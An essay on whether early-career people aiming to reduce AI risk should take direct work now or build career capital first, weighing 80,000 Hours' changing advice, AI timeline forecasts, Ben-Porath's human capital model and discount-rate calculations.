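# Useful work now or career capital first: how people early in their careers should choose when working on AI risk

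## The choice between useful work now and preparation for later

People early in their careers who want to reduce the risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can take the most useful job open to them this year, or first spend several years on training, contacts and credentials in the hope of doing much more later. Careers advisers have argued about this choice for over a decade, and it has become more pressing as forecasters have come to expect very capable AI sooner.

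Suppose a 22-year-old who has just finished a politics degree is offered a job as a junior AI policy researcher at a small think tank and a place on a two-year master's course at a good university. The job is *direct work*, meaning work that itself reduces AI risk. The master's would mostly build *career capital*, which is anything a person accumulates that raises their future impact, such as skills, contacts, credentials, reputation and savings. These categories overlap, since she would learn a lot in the job and might write something useful during the degree, but she can't do both full-time.

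She is *early-career*, meaning somewhere between the start of university and about five years into full-time work. People at this stage usually have little to offer yet, and they have decades to use what they learn, provided those decades are fairly normal.

*Transformative AI* is AI capable enough to change civilisation, for example by automating most work, or by being able to take over if its aims differ from ours. Nobody knows when or whether it will arrive. A graduate can still assign probabilities to possible dates, which people in the field call her *timelines*. Someone with short timelines puts much of the probability on the next few years.

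The usual way to choose under this sort of uncertainty is to compare the options' *expected values*. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose she would do 1 unit of good by taking the job, and she sees a 40% chance that transformative AI arrives too soon for the degree to be of any use. If the degree would otherwise let her do 1.5 times as much good as the job, its expected value is 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9, and she should take the job. If it would let her do twice as much, its expected value is 1.2, and she should study. This calculation is crude because it counts the job as equally useful whether transformative AI comes early or late, and a good part of the dispute is about whether it is.

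"AI risk" covers several dangers. One is loss of control, where AI systems pursue aims that people did not intend and people can no longer stop them. Another is misuse, such as someone using AI to help design a pathogen. A third is concentration of power, where one company or government uses AI to dominate everyone else. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, said in a May 2026 interview for its podcast that he still thinks loss of control is probably the most important and neglected of these risks. He also thinks people wrongly see it as a job only for technical researchers.

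People can work on AI risk in several ways. Technical research includes testing AI systems and finding ways to make them do what people intend. Policy work aims at laws, standards and treaties, while communications work explains the problem to the public and to decision-makers. Operations work keeps organisations running, through tasks such as hiring, accounting, management and finding an office. According to Todd, when 80,000 Hours asked organisations it considers impactful which people they most lacked, many named operations staff. A bookkeeper or a press officer therefore faces the question of whether to train first as much as a programmer does, though the length of useful training differs a lot between them.

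### How the advice changed

The idea of career capital began as advice about enjoying one's job. Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, popularised the term in a 2012 book. In *So Good They Can't Ignore You*, a Chicago Booth podcast interview about the book, he defined career capital as the sum of a person's rare and valuable skills. He was arguing against the advice to follow your passion. He had already argued in a blog post, *The Career Craftsman Manifesto*, that the things that make work good, such as autonomy and creativity, are scarce, and that a person needs something scarce to offer in exchange. He listed impact on the world among the things that make work good, but he was mainly explaining how people come to love what they do.

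80,000 Hours, a charity named after the number of hours in a typical career, applied the term to doing good. It is part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to help others most, using evidence and argument. In *Should you wait to make a difference?*, Todd (2014) described a choice very like the graduate's, between working for an effective charity next year and going to graduate school to perhaps have a larger effect later. 80,000 Hours summarised the article as recommending investing in skills and wealth early, partly because better opportunities would come along.

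80,000 Hours' career guide of 2016 and 2017 pushed in the same direction. It told readers to concentrate on "transferable" career capital, meaning skills, credentials and connections that are useful almost anywhere, and presented management consulting as a way to get them. Readers followed this advice. In a December 2017 entry on *Our mistakes*, the page where it records its errors, the charity worried that engaged readers were heading for consulting, software engineering and tech start-ups. It thought these were rarely the best first steps for people focused on its top problems, and now said that most such people should enter a priority field directly or perhaps go to graduate school.

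It gave three reasons. First, career capital specific to a problem is usually worth more to someone working on that problem than flexible capital. Second, jobs with immediate impact often build career capital too. Third, in some priority fields, later help was worth much less than immediate help, and the gap seemed to have widened. A year later the charity admitted that it had drafted two major articles on the subject but published neither. The old page therefore continued to misrepresent its views, and users of the movement's online forum criticised the charity for this.

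In 2023, 80,000 Hours replaced its earlier advice. *What you should know about our updated career guide* summarized the new advice as "get good at something useful". 80,000 Hours worried that a focus on transferable capital could lead people to neglect experience that the most impactful jobs require, such as time in an AI lab. Yet when it launched a series of articles on skills the same year, it thought many readers had come to undervalue career capital and were choosing jobs for their immediate impact. It wanted young people to put career capital first in most cases, and it held that even the decision to do a PhD in machine learning did not depend much on one's AI timelines.

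Then in 2025 80,000 Hours changed its strategy. It had ranked risks from AI as its top problem since 2016, but it had kept producing advice on many others. It now put its active effort into helping people work on the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The reasons it gave were about time:

- It found AGI by 2030 plausible, though far from guaranteed, and much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years before.
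- It saw a window for influence before governments and companies settle the laws and norms.
- Few people were working on the risks, and the charity thought it could bring in more.

Old articles stayed online, and the job board kept listing jobs outside AI, but with a higher bar for including them. The charity also said that not everyone who wants to maximise their impact should work on AI. It suggested that individuals check whether their behaviour matched their own best-guess timelines and consider projects that produce results sooner.

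One commenter on the announcement objected that the movement was losing its best general source of careers advice, which smaller groups could not quickly replace. She added that if transformative AI is five years away, the world needs people who have spent their careers on nuclear risk to be doing their best work now, whether or not they accept that forecast. Her second point bears on career capital because, on short timelines, the experience that counts is mostly experience people already have. A staff member replied that such work remains important, but that the charity's own next efforts would do the most good on AI.

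In May 2026 Todd published a book named after the charity. Publishers Weekly's review, *80,000 Hours*, describes it as an update of the guide he self-published in 2016. Newport's endorsement appears at the top of the publisher's page. In the current online guide, 80,000 Hours' *How to get good at something useful* warns against both failing to invest in yourself and staying too long in a corporate job or collecting generic credentials when you could already be doing something that matters.

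I don't think the dates show that the charity gradually came to value preparation less.

80,000 Hours' corrections in 2017 and 2023 were mostly about what readers had taken from its earlier advice, and they pointed in opposite directions. Its shift from recommending consulting to recommending experience in an AI lab changed which career capital to build but didn't settle how long to spend building it. Timelines became central only in 2025, so it matters when a piece of 80,000 Hours advice on this subject was written.

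### Why shorter forecasts sharpened the dispute

The date matters so much because the less time the graduate has left after her degree, the more it must increase her yearly impact to be worthwhile. Suppose she does nothing useful during the two-year degree, and that work on AI risk can make a difference for a fixed number of years from today. The *break-even multiplier* is how many times more impact per year she must have after training to make up for the delay. If the window is 40 years, she has 38 left after the degree, so the multiplier is 40/38, or about 1.05, which almost any decent course would achieve. The multiplier rises to 10/8, or 1.25, with a ten-year window and 5/3, or about 1.67, with five years. With three years, it is 3, because she would have only one year left after the degree.

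When most people expected to have several decades to act, their disagreements about urgency changed few decisions. Jack Clark of Anthropic now gives a 60% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028, and forecasts like this make it doubtful whether an ordinary degree is worth the time.

Training can still be worthwhile when time is short. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a person with five years left to work who spends one of them becoming 30% more productive. The other four years then produce as much as 5.2 years at the original rate, slightly more than the five years of work from starting at once. This calculation is a starting point, because in practice nobody knows how much time is left, and some years will matter more than others.

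### Two rules of thumb

Two rough rules have grown up in answer to all this, and Todd set out the case for each in the 80,000 Hours interview.

The first is "act as if time is short". Its supporters argue that if transformative AI comes soon, the world will be least prepared and the danger greatest, so a person's work will count for more than it would in a slower world. They can hold this view without believing that transformative AI will probably come soon. Someone who does what would be best in the short scenario gives up little if it doesn't happen, because they can usually find other worthwhile work afterwards, whereas preparation that finishes too late doesn't help.

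The second view is that people should build career capital first because they will be far more useful later. A student who has just started college may not have graduated by 2029, so they may be able to do little about a transition that early. Todd guesses that someone who has spent ten years rising to an influential government post could help perhaps 10 or 100 times as much as a fresh graduate. If he is roughly right, a young person could accept a substantial risk of being too late and still do more good in expectation. 80,000 Hours also holds that a few jobs do far more good than the rest, and that career capital is one of the main ways to reach them.

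The argument depends heavily on that factor of 10 or 100, which is an impression, not a measurement. The factor also compares a beginner with a person who succeeded. Many people who seek an influential post in government never get one, and an expected-value estimate has to include them. The first rule has a weakness too, because it assumes that a newcomer can do something useful straight away. If she can't, the extra importance of the early years does her little good.

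Supporters of both rules can accept the same method and still disagree about its inputs: how likely the short scenario is, how much more valuable work would be in it, and how quickly a particular person's usefulness would grow. Todd takes a middle position, advising most young people to aim at a date somewhat later than the shortest forecasts. He sees a stronger case for concentrating on the short scenario among established people, who have less to gain from further preparation.

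### Impact and a person's own life

Everything so far concerns impact, but the graduate may also have debts, a parent to support or a visa that depends on her studies. A master's degree could protect her against unemployment while adding nothing to her ability to reduce AI risk. The sources tend not to separate personal benefit from impact. Newport was writing about satisfaction, and 80,000 Hours defines career capital as anything that helps a person make a difference or find a fulfilling career.

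Savings keep a person secure and also let her take a risky or badly paid job that does a lot of good. The cautious option does not always make people happier. In Qureshi's summary of the May 2026 interview she hosted, Todd says he feels a bit less stressed when he has worked out what he can do and is doing his best at it.

A person should still separate the question of what she needs for herself from the question of which option has the most impact, because mixing them leads to bad reasoning. Someone who wants the safety of a degree may convince herself that it is the best thing she can do about AI. Someone alarmed by a forecast may drop a course or spend her savings for a job that does little good and leaves her badly placed if the forecast is wrong. It is more honest to decide first how much income, stability and time for other people she needs, and then compare the impact of the options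 that provide it. If only the master's does, she can take it for that reason, without having to believe that it also has the most impact.

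## What career capital is, how it grows and how it loses value

Whether two years of preparation would pay for the graduate depends on what she would accumulate in that time and how long it would stay useful. Career capital comes in several forms:

- Skills are what she can do, such as running an experiment on a language model or drafting an amendment to a bill.
- Contacts are people who might hire her, advise her or work with her.
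- Credentials are formal evidence of ability, such as a degree.
- Reputation is what people in a field already think of her work.
- Savings let her live without a salary for a while, for example after leaving a job that turns out to be useless.

In 80,000 Hours' *Career capital*, a chapter of the charity's guide published in May 2026, Todd counts reputation as a credential and also includes character, because people need to trust someone before they give her important work. He measures savings as "runway", how long a person could live comfortably with no income, which depends on her spending as well as her bank balance.

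*Should young EAs really focus on career capital*, an essay addressed to effective altruists, objects that the term "career capital" covers different kinds of thing. They grow and lose value differently, and having more of one often can't make up for lacking another. A graduate's savings, for example, can't replace a contact in a ministry. Her degree will look much the same on her CV in 20 years, but her knowledge of a particular AI system may be out of date within a year.

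Todd considers skills the most important part of career capital. Another essay, *The career and the community*, treats networks and credentials as just as important as skills. Its example is CSET, a technology-policy think tank at Georgetown University, whose founding team under Jason Matheny had excellent contacts and knew how American politics works. This seems only partly right for policy jobs, because contacts get a proposal read, but writing a good one still takes skill.

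### Capital for any job and capital for one field

Two years at a consulting firm would give the graduate transferable capital, since almost any employer would recognise the firm's name. If she spent those years on AI safety research instead, she would have published results and colleagues who know how she works. That record would be very valuable to a safety team but would matter little to a bank.

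Suppose the research would make her 60% more useful in work on AI risk but only 10% more useful elsewhere, while consulting would make her 30% more useful everywhere. If she thinks she has more than a 40% chance of staying in the field, she should expect research to build more capital. The figures are invented, but they show why someone undecided between problems might reasonably choose consulting, even though someone committed to AI risk shouldn't.

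80,000 Hours gives a simple test for whether to work at a company before joining a nonprofit. It compares someone who spends two years at a nonprofit with someone who spends two years at Deloitte, a large professional services firm, and then moves to the nonprofit. Starting at Deloitte makes sense only if it leads to a significantly more senior job at the nonprofit than two years there would have. Sometimes it does, as Kate's example suggests. She went straight from university to a nonprofit, reached a point where she could not advance, and spent several years in the corporate sector. She thinks she would have ended up ahead if she had started in the corporate sector.

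Field-specific skills don't always take years to learn. Daniel Ziegler could already code when he left college, and he wanted to work on AI safety. He asked Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, how to enter the field, and spent six weeks studying with a housemate. They read 20 to 30 papers and practised building the main algorithms, after which Ziegler got a research engineering job on OpenAI's safety team. Someone who can't already code, such as a typical politics graduate, would probably need longer.

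### Skill and the signal of skill

Employers can't see skill directly, so they look for signs of it. Earning a degree teaches some skills, and it also shows that the graduate was able and persistent enough to finish. The economist Bryan Caplan, whose figures 80,000 Hours cites, found that each of the first three years of college raises earnings by about 6%, while the final year raises them by about 30%. Students can hardly learn five times as much in their final year, so he argues that employers are paying for the degree itself. Other researchers disagree about how much of the extra pay is for skill.

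If Caplan is right, an interrupted degree is a bad investment. A student who leaves after three years has most of the knowledge but gets little more than a third of the rise in earnings that a completed degree brings. Someone who thinks events might interrupt her studies should therefore prefer training that is useful at every stage to training that is valuable only once completed.

Signals are also worth less for impact than for salary because, unlike skills, they don't improve the work itself. If a master's degree gets a graduate a job ahead of someone nearly as good, she receives the whole salary, but the world gains only the difference between her work and the other applicant's.

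Todd suggests asking whether you would still want a job if you could never tell anyone you had done it. This is a good check on chasing prestige, but it's too strict as a general rule. If a legislator's office interviews only people with a master's degree, getting one could still help an applicant use skills she already has, even if it teaches her nothing. She should find out whether the office actually requires the degree, since 80,000 Hours often meets experienced people who wrongly believe they need another degree to enter policy.

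### Ben-Porath's model

Economists have a standard account of how long people should keep investing in themselves. Ben-Porath (1967), in *The Production of Human Capital and the Life Cycle of Earnings*, set out to explain why people study when young and earn more later. Human capital here means only the capacity to earn, so it is narrower than career capital, but the same reasoning applies to both.

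If the graduate works full-time, she earns wK a year, where K is her stock of human capital and w is what she earns per unit of it. If she spends a fraction s of her time learning, she earns only w(1 − s)K, so learning costs her swK in lost earnings. Ben-Porath also included direct costs such as tuition, but Taber (2015) shows in *Ben-Porath Model* that these rise in proportion to the cost of time, so the simpler version can leave them out.

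What she gets in return is new capital, while some of the old capital decays at a yearly rate δ:

change in K = A(sK)^α − δK

A measures how good she is at learning. The learning term contains sK rather than just s because someone who already knows a lot learns more in an hour. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, so doubling her effort produces less than twice as much new capital, and it is wasteful to cram all her learning into one year.

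She then chooses s at each moment to maximise her total earnings up to a known final date T, discounting later earnings at a yearly rate r. To do this she needs to know what one more unit of capital is worth. It earns w in its first year, then a bit less each year, because part of it has decayed and because later earnings count for less. With T − t years left, these earnings add up to:

V = w × (1 − e^(−(r + δ)(T − t))) / (r + δ)

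The table gives V for w = 1 and a discount rate of 5%. A skill loses half its value in about 14 years if it decays at 5% a year, and in about three and a half years at 20%.

| Years left to use the skill | Value of one unit, 5% decay | Value of one unit, 20% decay |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 9.8 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

She should keep learning until producing another unit would mean giving up more than V. If α is one half, her best learning effort rises with the square of V. With slow decay, cutting her horizon from 40 years to five lowers V by 60% and that effort by about 84%. Raising decay from 5% to 20% with the horizon kept at 40 years lowers both by almost as much.

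The model predicts heavy investment at the start because a young person has many years to use new capital and gives up little income to get it. At first she may want to invest more than her whole stock of capital allows, in which case she studies full-time and earns nothing. As her capital grows and she has fewer years left to use it, she gradually shifts from learning to earning. She stops learning at T because new capital could no longer raise her earnings. *Simple Model of Human Capital Formation* (Heckman, 2022) reduces this to two periods and uses the phrase "can't take it with you" to explain why she invests nothing in the second.

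In this simple version, people who learn equally well put the same effective effort into learning, however much capital they start with. Someone with twice the capital therefore spends half as much of her time on it. This is one reason an established researcher should spend less of her week on training than a newcomer.

According to a wiki entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's online forum, the value of career capital is roughly proportional to the time remaining in a career. That holds only if there is little decay or discounting. Proportionality would make a unit of capital worth four times as much with 40 years left as with ten, but in the table it is worth only about 1.6 times as much with slow decay and 1.1 times with fast decay. Short timelines weaken the case for building a skill less if the skill would soon have gone stale anyway, because that case was weaker to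 begin with.

### Where altruistic careers differ

Ben-Porath assumed that people know when their working lives will end, though he said a complete analysis would have to include uncertainty. A graduate doesn't know when human work will stop making a difference to AI risk, and the chance that it happens in any given year acts much like a higher discount rate.

In Ben-Porath's model, a given amount of capital also earns her the same return every year, however the rest of the world changes, but work on AI risk may be worth far more in some years than in others. 80,000 Hours expects the most consequential moments to come when companies deploy truly advanced systems or governments sign key treaties, and advises people to get into the best position they can before then. If most of her impact would come in the last two years, she should train for longer than she would in Ben-Porath's model and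 then stop training quite suddenly.

The early years matter more in some jobs than in others. A campaigner who recruits people to a cause gets compounding returns, because those recruits can recruit others. In alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, Todd thinks the total amount of work done before AGI arrives matters most. A campaigner and a researcher who expect AGI at the same time could therefore have good reasons to train for different lengths of time.

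Ben-Porath also treated human capital as uniform, with every unit earning the same amount, but influence often grows in jumps. The graduate might need a particular mix of experience, contacts and credentials to get a senior government post, and have little influence until she has all of it. The last year of preparation could then be worth more than all the earlier ones combined, or nothing if she doesn't get the post. Todd's guess of 10 or 100 times more influence after ten years in government depends on a jump of this kind.

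Finally, the basic model divides her time between learning and earning. Ben-Porath saw that people often learn by doing their jobs, so their hours can't always be divided this way. This matters a lot for newcomers, many of whom learn research mainly by doing it. A training post has high *overlap* if she still produces a large share of a full-time worker's useful output while she trains. In such a post, she gives up much less useful work than she would by spending the same time in a classroom.

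The model is still a useful guide to direction, but she can't use it to work out how many years to study, since that depends on how much better she would get.

### When people do their best work

Earnings give a rough idea of how productivity grows. 80,000 Hours cites Guvenen and colleagues (2021), who used data on millions of American workers and found that average earnings rise by about 127% between the ages of 25 and 55 and peak around 50. Todd infers that most people take about 20 years to reach their most productive. The rise in earnings may overstate how much people improve. In Ben-Porath's model, young workers earn less than they could because they spend part of their time learning, so their pay later rises faster than their ability.

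Most of the growth comes early. According to US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures in the same chapter, earnings grow about 6.5% a year from ages 18 to 24, 3.3% from 25 to 34, and almost nothing from 45 to 54. At those rates, two years of ordinary progress in one's twenties adds between 7% and 13%. That is far below the 67% increase the graduate would need to justify a two-year delay if she had only five years to help. She would also make some of this progress in the job. On a short horizon, then, a course is worth the delay only if it does something unusual for her, such as opening up a much more useful kind of work.

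Research on scientists measures achievement more directly, though it concentrates on exceptional people. Jones (2005), in *Age and Great Invention*, studied Nobel Prize winners and great inventors and found that the age at which they produced their noted innovations rose by about six years over the twentieth century. An ageing workforce could have caused this by itself, so Jones used a statistical model to separate that effect from changes in how productive people are at each age. He found considerable evidence that innovators had become much less productive when young.

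*Age and Scientific Genius*, a 2014 review by Jones, Reedy and Weinberg, concludes that great scientific output typically peaks in middle age. Gizmodo's article on the study, *Why Genius Strikes in Your Late Thirties*, puts the peak in the late thirties and notes that the study was a working paper that had not been peer reviewed. The age varies a lot, and some scientists make their pioneering contributions much earlier or later.

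The age at which people do their most important work also depends on the kind of work. *Creative Careers* (Weinberg and Galenson, 2005) found that Nobel laureates in economics who reasoned from abstract principles did their most important work earlier than those who built up knowledge from experience. *Age dynamics in scientific creativity* (Jones and Weinberg, 2011), which also used data on Nobel laureates, found that the link between age and creativity varied more over time than across fields. Within a field, this link changed with the length and pattern of training and with how much of the important work was theoretical. The changes were especially strong in physics around the time quantum mechanics emerged.

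The studies that find a late-thirties peak don't justify waiting until then, because they begin with people who succeeded and so can't show what another year of training does for an average graduate. Longer training may itself delay when people start producing. AI safety also has less accumulated knowledge to master than chemistry. 80,000 Hours' *Which skills will be most valuable in the future?* notes that few people in AI governance have more than a couple of years' experience, so a newcomer can reach the front of the field relatively quickly.

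Sinatra and co-authors (2016) looked at the order of a scientist's papers instead of the scientist's age. They found that the most-cited paper falls at random in the sequence, so it is as likely to be the third as the thirtieth. This is consistent with a peak in middle age if scientists publish more papers in those years.

The result gives someone who can already do publishable research a reason to start now. If she would write 30 papers in a normal career but has time for only six before the window closes, the chance that her best paper is among them is 20%. Starting early enough to write nine raises that to 30%. But the sequence begins with a scientist's first paper, and most scientists have had years of training by then. The finding therefore shows that a capable researcher gains little by waiting until she feels ready, but not that a beginner should skip that training.

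### How AI wears skills out

AI can lower the value of a skill even when its owner is still just as good at it. Ten years ago 80,000 Hours told many people to learn to code, and for a long time this was good advice. US employment of software developers rose from about 1.35 million in 2015 to 2.08 million in 2024. 80,000 Hours now calls the question of whether to learn to code "much more ambiguous". Todd (2025), in *The skills AI will make more valuable (and how to learn them)*, thinks spending a month or two learning to code may have become more valuable, because AI tools help beginners do more, even if spending years on it has become less valuable.

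Automating part of a job can increase demand for the people who do it. After cash machines spread in the 1990s, American banks cut the number of clerks per branch from 21 to 13. Branches became cheaper to run, so the banks opened more of them, and total employment of clerks rose for two decades. Clerks talked to customers instead of counting money. Then online banking automated much more of the job, and employment fell. A skill can therefore gain value for years before losing it, and it's hard to predict when that will happen.

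Todd looks for four features in skills that will gain value. The most obvious is that AI is bad at them. Developers train AI on large amounts of text and then by reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error that works best when someone can check the answer quickly. Nobody can quickly check a decision about an organisation's strategy, and there is no large record of how good strategists work. In some cases people also want a human to be responsible, even if AI could do the job.

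He also favours skills that become more useful as AI improves. Tailoring bespoke Neapolitan suits is hard to automate, but better AI doesn't make it more valuable. Choosing which scientific problems to give to AI systems, by contrast, becomes more important as those systems get better at solving them.

The third feature is that people would use much more of the product if it became cheaper. This is true of taxi rides but not of tax returns, since most people file only one a year. The last feature is that others can't learn the skill quickly. Waiting tables at an expensive restaurant may resist automation, but many people could switch to it, which holds wages down. Electricians take longer to train, and in Virginia, where companies are building many data centres, they earn 37% more than the national average.

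Todd recommends skills that are already valuable and have at least two of these features. The features mainly explain which skills are well paid, but the graduate cares about impact. Companies will pay well for people who make AI more capable, and that work could add to the risk she wants to reduce. Funders and governments largely decide how many people work on AI safety, so a large unmet need doesn't guarantee a job. The features are most useful to her for judging how long a skill will stay valuable, after she has decided that it helps with AI risk.

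Even that is difficult, because there are fewer and fewer things AI does badly. In June 2025 Todd wrote that AI could handle software tasks of about an hour. By May 2026, in the 80,000 Hours interview, he described it as very good at software tasks lasting several hours, and said the length of the tasks it can manage may be growing as much as eightfold a year. He had also heard from people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that their tools were doing more and more of the research independently. These reports are insiders' impressions rather than measurements, but they concern the work that many technical newcomers are training for.

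Todd illustrates how suddenly growth like this could arrive. If AI does 0.5% of a job in one year and that share grows eightfold annually, it does 4% the next year and 32% the year after, and a year later it can do almost everything. Someone who looked at the job in the second year would see little reason to worry, and might still be training for it when the skill lost most of its value.

Todd replies that the part of the work people still do becomes more valuable until automation is nearly complete. Software engineers now direct several AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, and some say they are busier than before because so much code needs checking. The ability to check it well has therefore become more valuable. In an economic model from Epoch AI, a research institute, wages rise about tenfold and then collapse if AI eventually does every task, but keep rising if people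 remain necessary for just 1% of tasks. Both scenarios are hypothetical, and Todd says he doesn't know which is more likely.

I think his reply is right about people who already have the skill, but much less reassuring for people about to spend years acquiring it. Suppose the ability to check AI-written research doubles in value over the next four years and then becomes worthless. Someone who learns it in three months benefits from nearly the whole rise, while someone who needs three years has only one year to use it. Ben-Porath's constant rate of decay doesn't describe this pattern well. A closer description would give each skill its own end date, which may come long before the person's career ends.

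For this reason Todd considers long training less attractive than it was, though he still thinks a year or two can be worthwhile. He makes an exception for true expertise, because experts will have to oversee AI systems and make the important decisions. But the standard for expertise will keep rising as AI improves, so he recommends this route only to people who can reach the front of a field fast enough and stay there. A doctorate is therefore more likely to be worthwhile if it allows useful research along the way.

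Contacts, reputation and savings are less exposed to automation than most technical skills. Todd expects voters to want real people making government decisions for some time, so knowing whom to persuade and how would remain valuable. He also sees an argument for saving more, in case wages eventually fall. The graduate can also use savings at once if her forecast changes, whereas a half-finished degree may be worth very little.

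## Discount rates for work done later in a career

Career capital can keep its value but still come too late to be of much use. A *discount rate* is the percentage by which the value of work falls for each year it is delayed. The higher the rate, the less time the graduate can justify putting into training. She might apply one because she cares less about distant benefits, because transformative AI could arrive before she does the work, because other people could take the best opportunities first, or because she might leave the field.

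Economists use the term *pure time preference* for caring less about a benefit only because it comes later. Most moral philosophers reject it for benefits to others, since someone a safety standard saves in 2040 matters as much as someone it saves in 2030. Frank Ramsey, who in 1928 worked out the mathematics of how much a nation should save, thought the practice ethically indefensible. Some economists reply that governments should respect the impatience citizens show in their own saving. That argument doesn't apply to the graduate, who isn't spending taxpayers' money, and a small rate would hardly affect her choice. At 1% a year, waiting two years reduces the value of her work by about 2%. The other reasons for discounting matter more, because each would make her later work achieve less.

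### The break-even multiplier

The earlier calculations used a five-year or ten-year window, giving equal weight to every year inside it and no weight to years outside it. A more general version gives each year its own weight.

Let w(t) be the value of work done t years from now, relative to the same work done today. If the graduate starts at once and does 1 unit of good a year, her total is the sum of w(t) over all future years. If she trains for n years, does nothing useful in that time and then does M units a year, her total is M times the sum of w(t) from year n onwards. She breaks even when the two totals are equal:

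M = total weight of all years ÷ weight of the years left after training

Suppose the weight falls at a constant rate r with no end date, so that w(t) = e^(−rt). Adding up all the weights from today onwards gives 1/r, and adding them up from year n onwards gives e^(−rn)/r. Dividing the first total by the second leaves:

M = e^(rn)

| Discount rate | One year of training | Two years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
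| 5% | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.28 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.65 |
| 25% | 1.28 | 1.65 | 3.49 |

At an annual discount rate of 10%, five years of training must make a student 65% more useful to justify the delay, which a good programme might do. At 25%, it must make her three and a half times as useful, which few programmes do for the average student.

At a discount rate of 10% a year, a career's finite length makes little difference for a young person. If she has 40 years of work ahead of her, a two-year delay needs a multiplier of 1.23 to break even, compared with 1.22 if her career never ended. The multiplier rises to 1.40 if she has only ten years left.

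The formula can also account for useful work she does while building career capital. If she is a fraction q as productive as a full-time worker during that time, the multiplier at a constant rate is 1 + (1 − q)(e^(rn) − 1). For five years at 10%, the required multiplier is 1.32 if she is half as productive, compared with 1.65 if she does no useful work.

M compares the trained graduate with the person she would have become by working, so she needs to become slightly more than 1.22 times as useful as she is today.

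### The chance of being too late

The *hazard rate* is the chance that transformative AI arrives in a given year if it has not already arrived. If human work on AI risk is useless after that, a constant hazard rate of 10% a year has the same effect as a 10% discount rate.

People usually sum up their timelines with a median, the date by which they think transformative AI is 50% likely to have arrived, but this is a poor guide to how long to train. Two people could both have medians ten years away, even if one is certain that it will arrive in exactly ten years and the other expects a constant hazard of 6.9% a year. To be worth taking, a two-year course would have to multiply the first person's impact by at least 1.25, but the second's by only 1.15. The first should refuse a ten-year path whatever the benefit, while the second should accept it if it would more than double her impact.

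In a 2023 calculation, Alex Lawsen, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, used a whole probability distribution for the arrival of AGI instead of its median. The distribution came from a question on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The forecasters' median was July 2027, but they gave only a 7% chance to 2027 itself. They gave a 9% chance that an existing system already met the question's criteria, and a 41% chance to a date after January 2029, then six years away.

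Lawsen assumed for the sake of argument that work would be useless after AGI. Under the forecast he used, starting at once had a 91% chance of being early enough to help, and starting six years later had a 41% chance. The delay therefore kept 41/91, or 45%, of the value, so waiting would be better for anyone who became more than about 2.2 times as useful by doing so. He didn't trust the forecast enough to take the figure literally, and he thought a person's suitability for a PhD mattered much more than timelines did.

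The same calculation can use Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and is one of the best-known people with short timelines. Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026) splits the forecast by American presidential term. Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance that such AI arrives during the current term, which ends in January 2029, 35% to the next term, 13% to the one after that and 24% to all later dates.

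A six-year delay starting in January 2027 would end in January 2033, and 37% of Kokotajlo's probability lies after that. The delay therefore keeps 37% of the value and needs a multiplier of 2.7. (The true share is slightly higher, because some of his probability was on 2026.) A course ending in 2033 has more than a one-in-three chance of ending in time, though it would look pointless to anyone who planned only around his median of 2030. A two-year delay would keep 72% of the value and need a multiplier of about 1.4.

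The fall from 45% to 37% since Lawsen's calculation would probably be larger if both figures were based on the same milestone, because Kokotajlo was forecasting much more capable AI than the Metaculus question described.

Ord is less confident that AI will come soon. His median date for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval that runs from three years to 100 years. He defines transformative AI roughly as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. He argues that everyone should have a similarly broad distribution, because well-informed people disagree so much and most of them are very uncertain. Even Kokotajlo's 80% interval runs from 2027 to after 2050.

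Ord, who wrote *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's survival, used to think there was no time to write another. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have much effect, including the time to plan it, find a publisher, write it, publish it and reach readers. He sees about a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives within five years. A book that would do a lot of good in a world without that danger therefore keeps 80% of its expected value, so it needs to be only 1.25 times as good to match an option that has its effect immediately.

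The same reasoning applies to a five-year training programme. But Ord adds that work on AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, and that this sometimes matters more than the chance of being too late. He guesses that when a person's best option takes five to ten years to have an impact, it is still their best option about half the time after accounting for timelines. The guess rests on the plausible claim that people's best option is often several times better than their second best.

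His examples of slow projects include founding an organisation, starting a research field and completing a PhD. In 2009, he and the philosopher William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. This is good evidence that slow projects can pay off, but weaker evidence for long preparation, because Ord was still a young academic when he started the organisation, and starting early gave it 17 years to grow.

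### Uncertainty makes the rate fall with time

Ord and Lawsen multiply the value of a project by the chance that it finishes in time. This is right for a book that has most of its effect at once. But a career has effects over many years, so it also matters how many useful years remain, and uncertainty about the hazard rate can make a large difference to that number.

The economist Martin Weitzman showed in the 1990s that someone who is unsure which discount rate is correct should use a lower one for more distant dates. Suppose the graduate thinks it equally likely that the hazard is 3% a year and that it is 30%. The chance that transformative AI has not arrived after t years is the average of the two possibilities:

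½e^(−0.03t) + ½e^(−0.3t)

After five years, the chance is 86% if the hazard is low and 22% if it is high, which averages 54%. A constant rate of 12.3% would give the same average. The equivalent rate is lower over longer periods.

| Years from now | Chance that transformative AI has not arrived | Equivalent constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 54% | 12.3% |
| 10 | 40% | 9.3% |
| 20 | 28% | 6.4% |

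The average of 3% and 30% is 16.5%, but that rate is correct only for the immediate future. If ten years pass without transformative AI, the graduate will have strong evidence that the hazard was low all along, and the probability of the 30% hazard will have fallen from 50% to about 6%.

The effect on a career is larger than the table suggests. If the graduate has 40 working years ahead of her, a five-year delay requires a multiplier of 1.37. Assuming a constant 12.3% rate with no end date would raise that to 1.85. The first figure is lower because about 96% of the weight left after five years comes from the low-hazard case, where she has decades to use her training.

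This is a real argument for preparation, but it leaves out that a given amount of work may change the outcome more if the transition comes early.

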